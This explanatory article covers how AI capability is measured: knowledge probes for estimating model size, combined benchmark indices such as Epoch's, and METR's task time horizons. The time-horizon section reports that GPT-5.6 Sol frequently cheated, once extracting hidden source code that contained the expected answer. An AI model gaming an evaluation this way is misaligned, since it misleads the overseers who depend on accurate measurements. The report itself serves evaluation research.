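| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |

VibeThinker-3B matched models more than 200 times its size on AIME and came close on LiveCodeBench. In eight LeetCode programming contests from April and May 2026, 123 of its 128 submissions passed all the tests, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. The contests contained only 32 problems, with four attempts at each, so a gap of one or two submissions means little.

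VibeThinker-3B and the large models all score close to the maximum on AIME, so AIME can't show that they are equally capable. OJBench, a programming benchmark, leaves more room for differences, and VibeThinker-3B trailed the three largest models on it by 10 to 16 points. Size, or something correlated with it, still seems to help with harder programming.

On GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, the gap to the same three models is 12 to 17 points. Xu and colleagues explain this gap with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They propose that reasoning fits into a small number of parameters because it consists of a limited set of reusable procedures, such as searching for a solution, checking constraints and correcting errors, while broad knowledge needs more because it consists of a great many separate facts that each take up space.

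An experiment with extra test-time compute fits this explanation, since working longer can correct a mistake in reasoning but can't supply a fact the model never stored. VibeThinker-3B made 32 attempts at each problem, listed five key claims from each attempt and tried to refute them. Each attempt's weight was the share of its claims that survived, raised to the fifth power, so one failed claim out of five cut the weight to 0.33. The final answer was the one with the highest total weight. This method removed about half of the model's errors on AIME 2026 but only 9% of its errors on GPQA Diamond.

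Training data also matters, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, beat it by six points on GPQA Diamond while doing much worse in mathematics and programming. VibeThinker-3B came from a base model specialised in code. Its predecessor, VibeThinker-1.5B, trailed the leading models on GPQA by 20 to 40 points. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), the report on that model, attributed its weaker programming results mainly to a base model trained mostly on mathematics.

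GPQA is also a mixed test, because its questions require both knowledge and reasoning. *What a Model Doesn't Know Tells You How Big It Is* (Jason, 2026) reports that GPQA scores at a fixed parameter count have risen by about two points a month. Scores on SimpleQA's factual questions have barely changed. A test of what size predicts should therefore use facts that a model can't work out by reasoning.

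### Inferring size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses a test of factual knowledge to estimate the size of closed models. The idea is that a model has to store facts such as the year a particular university was founded. Even if it can narrow the year to a range of 500, it needs about 9 bits of information to pick the right one. Earlier experiments suggest that a transformer can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows enough facts can't be very small.

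The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers, from the capitals of well-known countries to the work of computer scientists with a few dozen citations. Li sorted the questions using six reference models, ranging in size from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest reference model that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier contains the questions that none of them could answer.

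In the revised version of the paper, a model's score A is its average accuracy over the tiers. Li fitted

A = α × log₁₀N + β

to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The fit explained 91% of the variation in scores, and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three.

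This relationship is much closer than the one between training compute and MMLU-Pro scores, and it has been stable over time. Among 100 open models released from September 2023 to June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Improved training has made small models far better at reasoning without noticeably increasing the number of obscure facts they know.

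For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for active count. That makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, caution that the gap in an earlier version of these figures was partly an artefact, because most of the active counts fell in a narrow range of about 10 to 40 billion. They still found that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters scored like a dense model of that size, not like one with 37 billion.

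### Three estimates for GPT-5.5

To estimate a closed model's size, Li solves the fitted equation for N:

N = 10^((A − β)/α).

A small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated size. With the revised slope of 0.159, one extra percentage point raises the estimate by 16%, and five points double it.

The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer and gave no points for "I don't know". According to the text, a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. Benjamin and Lawrence found that without this floor, the average score of models with fewer than a billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, because small models guess a lot and are usually wrong. The average for models with more than 500 billion parameters fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The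 line relating score to size became almost twice as steep, so a high score implied far fewer parameters than before.

They also found 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used names shared by more than one well-cited person.

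After they removed these questions and the floor, the estimate for GPT-5.5 dropped to about 1.5 trillion parameters. In Benjamin and Lawrence's view, this sixfold change shows that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices to give a trustworthy figure for leading closed models, and they don't present the lower estimate as the model's likely size. The relationship between size and knowledge among open models held in all their checks, as did the lack of improvement over time.

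Li then revised the paper, dropping the penalty for wrong answers and excluding 89 ambiguous questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That interval contains both earlier figures but may still be too narrow, because only two of the models used to fit the line have more than about a trillion parameters.

Scores can also change when the parameter count doesn't. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 points higher with reasoning turned on, which would make the same model 12 times as large by the formula. The average gain over 30 models was only 2.3 points, and some models did worse. Training a model to decline when it is unsure can also lower its estimated size. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus, with reasoning off, fell by more than 80%, from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version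 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

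## Capability indices built from many benchmarks

A test of obscure facts can give a rough idea of a model's size, but it leaves out reasoning, where small models have improved most. To compare what models can do, researchers test them on many kinds of task and combine the results into one score, called a capability index. Calculating it doesn't require knowing a model's parameter count or training compute, so it works for closed models too.

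### Why one benchmark isn't enough

A benchmark can't distinguish between two models that both fail every question or both answer every question correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives the example of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score close to 100%. Early models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years, and some within months, so no single benchmark can measure progress over a long period.

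Most results are also missing. Nobody runs old models on every new test, and developers stop running tests their models have mastered. After dropping every model with three or fewer scores, Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. Averaging the available scores would be unfair, because a weak model tested only on easy benchmarks could rank above a strong one tested only on hard ones.

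A common scale is still plausible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a science test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

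### Item response theory

Examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. They often use item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In the version that *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) applies to language models, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

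p = σ(α(θ − δ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here δ is the question's difficulty and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When θ = δ, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A simpler version sets α to 1 for every question.

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, treated each benchmark as a single question. Results for individual questions are often unavailable, but overall scores are easy to find, so this let them cover more benchmarks and a longer period. One drawback is that a question's weight depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count about twice as much.

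### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI runs a continuously updated version of this work. Google DeepMind paid for the original paper, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b the benchmark's slope. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has a slope of 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. The ARC-AGI puzzles are about as difficult but have a slope of 0.21, and the same rise takes only 13 points.

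Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with a capability of 150 has an expected score of σ(1), or 73%, on the easier one and σ(−1), or 27%, on the harder. A newer model has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 40%. Solving the formula for its capability gives

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α = 160 + ln(0.4/0.6)/0.1 ≈ 156,

where s is the score. Its expected score on the easier benchmark is therefore 83%, although nobody has run it. The older model makes this possible because it took both tests. Its log-odds were +1 on one and −1 on the other, and at a slope of 0.1 that difference of 2 puts the benchmarks 20 points apart.

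With real data, the capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a program estimates them together. Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve every slope. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead uses a scale with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

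Before fitting the index, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and for faulty questions. On a test with four options, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%, because guessing alone would give 25% and the other 15 points are a fifth of the 75 points above that. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 43% of the problems in the main part of the first version of FrontierMath were faulty, so a raw score of 40% counts as 70% of what a model could achieve. The current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

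The index now uses Bayesian fitting, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average of these values and an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the formula is right. The two anchor models have no interval because their index scores are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

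Scores near either end are nearly useless because small errors have a large effect. At a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 53% adds about 1 point to the estimated capability, while a rise from 95% to 98% adds more than 9, and a handful of badly marked questions could produce either. The Bayesian version allows for this. From its noise formula, the weight of a benchmark in a model's estimate is roughly proportional to

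α² × s(1 − s)/noise²,

where s is the expected score. A test on which the model is expected to score 50% counts about five times as much as one on which it is expected to score 95%. Steep benchmarks also count for more. At equal noise, ARC-AGI would have nearly seven times the weight of WeirdML for a model close to 50% on both. The index has weights, then, as any average does, but the data set them.

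The paper's estimates for OpenAI's models show how far ability had come apart from size and training compute by 2025.

| Model | Estimated capability |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 2.29 |
| o1-mini (high effort) | 2.16 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.66 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |

OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its mini models, but it sells them as small and cheap. Two mini models that reason at length scored above GPT-4.5, which was probably trained with more compute than any earlier OpenAI model. GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason at length, scored slightly above the original GPT-4.

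### Factors and training compute

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced observational scaling laws in 2024 to predict performance without training a series of models for the experiment. The method also infers hidden abilities from benchmark scores, but it takes training compute into account.

The first method is principal component analysis. It starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A few components capture much of the variation in scores.

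The other part relates each component S to training compute C, separately for each family of models f:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f.

Models in a family share a design and similar data, so they differ mainly in compute. Another family may have a different line because its developer gets more or less capability from each FLOP. If a tenfold increase in compute raises S by 1 in both families, and one family's line is 0.5 higher, that family needs only about a third as much compute (1/10^0.5) to reach the same S. Better data and distillation from a teacher model whose compute isn't counted would both raise ν. The calculation requires each model's compute, which developers of the leading closed models no longer publish.

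Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted their capability estimates against compute for three generations of Meta's Llama. Within a generation, ten times the compute raised a model's estimated capability by between 0.28 and 0.46 units. GPT-4.5, trained with perhaps ten times GPT-4's compute, scored 0.49 units higher than GPT-4, close to what the Llama results would suggest. GPT-5 scored another 0.56 units higher, probably with a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5's.

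*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an early factor study that found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension, the largest, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, so size accounted for about half of the variance between models on that factor (0.70² = 0.49).

### Weighted averages

The simplest index is a weighted average, and the most widely quoted is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0.1 has four categories, each worth 25% of the score, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

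| Category | Tests and weights |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Its score on the index is the average of these four, 26.

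Anyone can check this arithmetic. Artificial Analysis also runs the tests itself under standard conditions, so it doesn't depend on figures that developers choose to report. But every model has to take every test, and people have to choose the weights. An average also counts a rise from 50% to 60% on a test the same as a rise from 89% to 99%. In the Epoch formula, with a slope of 0.1, the first rise corresponds to 4 points of capability and the second to 25.

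An average also stops showing progress on any test that the best models have mastered, so Artificial Analysis has to keep replacing tests, and the scores change when it does. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), lmlearning.cn's copy of the leaderboard from the end of May, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 61 and the open model Kimi K2.6 at 54 on version 4.0. When Artificial Analysis launched version 4.1 in June, Opus 4.8 had 56 and Kimi K2.6 had 43, which widened the gap from 7 points to 13.

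An index score also depends on which models grade the tests. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade some of its tests and reported a slight rise in scores. That may be why GLM-5.2 rose from 51 in July to 53 later in August, when Willison compared it with Qwen 3.8 27B.

Epoch AI's scores can shift too, because each new result changes the joint fit. Epoch AI says a model's score may change slightly even when its own data haven't. But Epoch AI adds new benchmarks to the same scale instead of replacing the old ones, which makes it possible to follow progress for years.

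### Measuring the pace of progress

With a common scale, researchers can measure which model led and for how long. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Economists can also use such scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates one capability number per model to track the quality-adjusted price of AI services.

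Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had sped up by fitting two straight lines to the capability of leading models, with the point where the lines met estimated from the data. The break came in spring 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. In simulations, the method detected a real doubling of speed within two or three months when the noise was moderate, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. They recommend treating a positive result as a reason to look further.

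In a further analysis in April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight candidate curves on four measures: its index, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete), an index of mathematics tests, and one built from the second version of WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the following months, then added another data point and repeated this. For the first three measures, the best predictions came from a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest.

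WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such tight conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a change in the trend. Epoch AI adds that the three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

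A change in the tests could produce part of the same pattern. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning, and their fitted slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Fitting programs tend to estimate slopes as closer to a common value than they really are. Suppose a new benchmark's true slope is 0.15 but the program estimates 0.10. When models rise from 27% to 73% on it, their log-odds grow by 2. The real capability gain is 13 points, but the estimated gain is 20. Steady progress would then look 1.5 times as fast once the new tests arrived.

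This account would explain why WeirdML, a single test used throughout, shows no break. But it doesn't rule out a real acceleration, and the jump from GPT-4o to o1 on mathematics was too large for a modest error in slopes to explain. It is still unclear how much of the factor of 1.95 comes from the tests.

Anthropic adopted its own version of the index in April 2026, in the system card (the safety and testing report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. To check whether progress was accelerating, it divided the recent rate of progress by the earlier rate, using three possible starting points for the recent period, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The range is wide mostly because there are few frontier models from which to estimate the trends.

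Anthropic was most unsure about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could make the same model look stronger or weaker. Most of the tests were too easy, with a difficulty below Mythos Preview's level. Anthropic attributed the bend in the trend to specific human research advances, which it wouldn't describe publicly.

Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier models on the company's capability index. Those models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, so it reached its score roughly five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only 1 point above the same line. In September, Anthropic estimated Mythos 5.1's score at 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169, which roughly continued the trend since Mythos Preview. The interval spans nine or ten months of progress at the old rate, and it extends further above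 the estimate than below it, as one would expect when hard tests are scarce. METR also used Anthropic's index when it later estimated that the company's progress had nearly doubled in speed.

### Is there one general ability?

All of these indices reduce a model to one number. Ho and colleagues admit that this can't be strictly right and say they chose it for simplicity. They tested this simplification by using each model's number to predict its scores on individual benchmarks. The predictions explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 71% on those with more than 25.

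The errors had a pattern. On the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, several Claude models fell short and Gemini models did well.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Greg Burnham, examined what remains in benchmark scores after general capability is removed. In a principal component analysis, the first component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and explained about half of the variation in scores. The second explained barely more variation than chance would produce. It had positive weights on tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights on tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the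 five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. One deep ability may underlie many tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. Alternatively, developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at once, because customers want all of them and the companies can afford the work. Newer models would then beat older ones on nearly every test, and the scores would correlate just as strongly without a shared ability.

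The two explanations imply different results on tasks that no developer has prepared for. If the scores reflect one underlying ability, a model with a high index should do well on an unfamiliar task. If developers have to work on each improvement separately, the index accurately summarizes the tasks in it but is a poor guide to others. Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the second view, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. An unusual benchmark that no model had been trained for would be a good test, but outsiders don't know what the models have been trained on.

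A single scale cannot fit the data once people are included. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and score near chance on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. If a person scores above 50% on ARC-AGI and below 50% on GPQA, the formula requires GPQA to be the more difficult benchmark. For a model with the opposite results, the formula requires ARC-AGI to be more difficult, and no choice of slopes can satisfy both requirements.

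Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker several abilities, and each benchmark a set of weights called loadings:

expected score = σ(K₁θ₁ + K₂θ₂ + … − D).

In August 2026, researchers fitted a four-ability version of Epoch AI's statistical model to results from AI models and nine levels of human test-taker, from average people to committees of experts. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent work, and older question-answering tests. The best AI models were probably above every human level in science, but on abstract puzzles they were around the level of a skilled generalist and behind experts.

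The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. Part of that gain comes from the human results, which a single scale is bound to fit badly, so it doesn't prove that four numbers are needed to describe models alone. Only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated runs of the program produced the same four abilities only after the researchers built in the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists and that newer models in a family are probably better than older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently. People appeared ahead on the old question-answering tests mainly because nobody had run the newest models on them.

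Item response theory can show that a single ability score doesn't fit the data, as happens in some fields. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied it to 192 models and 5,255 questions about harmful requests, needless refusals and truthfulness, and found that one number couldn't summarise the results. For capability, one number is a reasonable first approximation among language models of similar design. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general index. A model that scores 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics index does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160.

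### A scale without a natural unit

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The benchmark scores can't establish that. To see why, define a new scale K = e^(C/10) and give each benchmark a new difficulty E = e^(D/10). For a slope of 0.1, the formula becomes

expected score = K/(K + E).

Both scales give the same predictions and fit the data equally well. But a developer that gains 10 points a year on the first scale multiplies its score by 2.7 every year on the second, so whether AI progress looks steady or explosive depends on which scale a researcher chooses.

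A point on the logistic scale has no fixed meaning across benchmarks, because their slopes differ. Ten more points multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, so a fixed meaning can't be the reason to treat the scale as the natural one. Even if the slopes were equal, the scale would only provide a unit for answering benchmark questions. Epoch AI accepts that doubling the odds of a right answer needn't double a model's usefulness. When Epoch launched the index, 5 extra points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

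Many uses of the index don't depend on the unit. Changing from C to K doesn't change the models' order or their predicted scores. If models start improving twice as fast on a particular day, the rate just after that day is also twice the rate just before it on any smooth scale. But whether progress accelerated gradually over several years does depend on the scale, as does whether the latest advance was larger than one made in 2023.

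### One model, several scores

An index also needs a rule for models with adjustable effort. Artificial Analysis gives each setting its own entry. On version 4.0, GPT-5.5 scored 60 at extra-high effort, 59 at high and 57 at medium, according to the copy on lmlearning.cn. Anthropic also fits each setting as if it were a separate model, then uses the best setting for its trend.

Epoch AI publishes a single value for each model, based on its highest score on each benchmark at any setting. The stated purpose is to capture the upper end of what a model can do, which suits a regulator or forecaster better than a buyer. A model may do best on one benchmark at maximum effort and on another at a lower setting, so the value can combine results that a customer couldn't get from any one setting. The value also doesn't show how much each answer cost. A new model with six settings has six chances to record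 its best score, and the index doesn't adjust for this when comparing it with an old model that has only one.

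## Task length and cost as measures of ability

A point on a capability index has no fixed meaning outside the index, and the index usually leaves out what each answer cost. Researchers have tried to solve both problems by using two familiar units, the hours a skilled person would need for a task and the dollars needed to complete it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person would take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

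1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people take one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks.
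2. Staff connect the model to a harness and adjust the set-up on a small separate group of tasks. The model then attempts every task in the main set six times, up to a limit on tokens and time.
3. Software and human reviewers look for cheating. A cheating attempt normally counts as a failure.
4. A program fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
5. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those levels.

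The curve has the form

p(t) = σ(β × log₂(h/t)).

Here σ is the same logistic function as in Epoch AI's index, t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averaged roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

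GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes. If its slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, its chance of completing a 34-minute task, which is two doublings shorter, is σ(1.2), or 77%. Its chance of completing a nine-hour task, which is two doublings longer, is 23%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% time horizon is ln(4)/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% time horizon, or about 28 minutes.

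These chances are averages over different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

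### From seconds to hours

GPT-2, from 2019, could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* In November 2025, METR put the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The table gives later values from METR's data file, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

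| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
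| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% time horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% time horizon. The two values imply a slope of 0.41 for Opus and 0.66 for Gemini, and the models' curves cross at a task length of a little over two hours. These estimates suggest that Gemini is more reliable on shorter tasks and Opus on longer ones, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be noise.

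The measured pace of progress also depends on the tasks used. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, the estimated doubling time of time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the implied growth from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold.

### Running out of long tasks

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. Long tasks are hard to make because each has to be a single piece of work. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could divide the problems among themselves. A real long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. At $150 an hour, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000, and a failed attempt gives no completion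 time.

The intervals are wide because there are too few long tasks. Tasks that a model completes about half the time are the most informative. Near-perfect results on ten-minute tasks give almost no information about whether success falls to 50% on 10-hour tasks or 40-hour tasks. For Opus 4.6, the few long tasks rule out a time horizon much below five hours but set almost no upper limit.

With so few informative tasks, the estimates depend more on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization (a penalty that discourages extreme values in the fit), which lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was originally about 14.5 hours.

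Estimates differ even more depending on how cheating is counted. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

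In its January update, METR increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In May 2026 it added Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of October, Metavert had found no later additions, so the chart has no values for the newest frontier models.

METR has also turned to other evidence. METR (2026) examined how AI companies use agents internally and found that the agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker on projects that needed strategic judgement. METR's *Notes* describe an August study of whether discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and cybersecurity had become more frequent. METR used Anthropic's capability index in its autumn assessment of the company.

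### Clean tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR agrees that this limits what the time horizon means. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found a substantial drop in performance when people judged the whole result instead of running tests. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

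The small number of tasks also makes the measure vulnerable to training aimed at it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models in 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range where the suite had 14 tasks with publicly known topics. A developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Models have since passed that range, but the suite has even fewer tasks at the longest lengths.

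Data on how AI companies use their own models pose a more direct challenge. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from company figures that models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert capability-index scores into METR's time horizon are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

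Part of this gap arises because METR defines length as the time a task takes a capable person new to the project, such as a freelancer. Someone who knows the work well may be much faster, and Naam estimates the difference at up to tenfold. That would reduce the nine hours to about 53 minutes, still more than three times the OpenAI figure. The nine hours is also an extrapolation, since the longest 80% time horizon in METR's data is 3.1 hours. A tenth of that would be 19 minutes, close to what Naam calculated for OpenAI, though for an older model.

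Time horizons may be growing more slowly in real work than on METR's benchmark. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that pattern held, users would have to scale down the benchmark results by a growing factor. A constant factor would be enough if real work resembled the other fields METR studied, which had different time horizons but similar exponential trends. Five months at one company is too short a record to establish that growth is slower in real work, especially since the tasks people give to agents may have become harder as the agents improved.

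### Putting cost beside score

A time horizon also depends on how much the evaluator spends. METR normally gives a model enough tokens for its success rate to level off, so the result describes the best the model can do and is a poor guide to the performance a typical user would pay for. Some scores never level off. *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a survey by METR (2026), quotes Kapoor and colleagues on AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from nearly zero on the first try to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

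The survey treats a model's score as a curve, s(x), where x is the amount spent. An evaluator can fix the budget and compare scores, or fix a score and compare how much must be spent for each model to reach it. The two methods can give opposite impressions of progress. Gundlach and colleagues, quoted in the survey, observe that a fixed level of capability gets much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive.

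Plotting score against cost avoids having to choose one budget. The options worth considering form the Pareto frontier, the set for which no alternative is both cheaper and better. In ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, with the adapter that preserves the model's reasoning, only two of the six effort settings are on the frontier: max, which cost the least, and high, which scored best. The other four cost more and scored lower than max.

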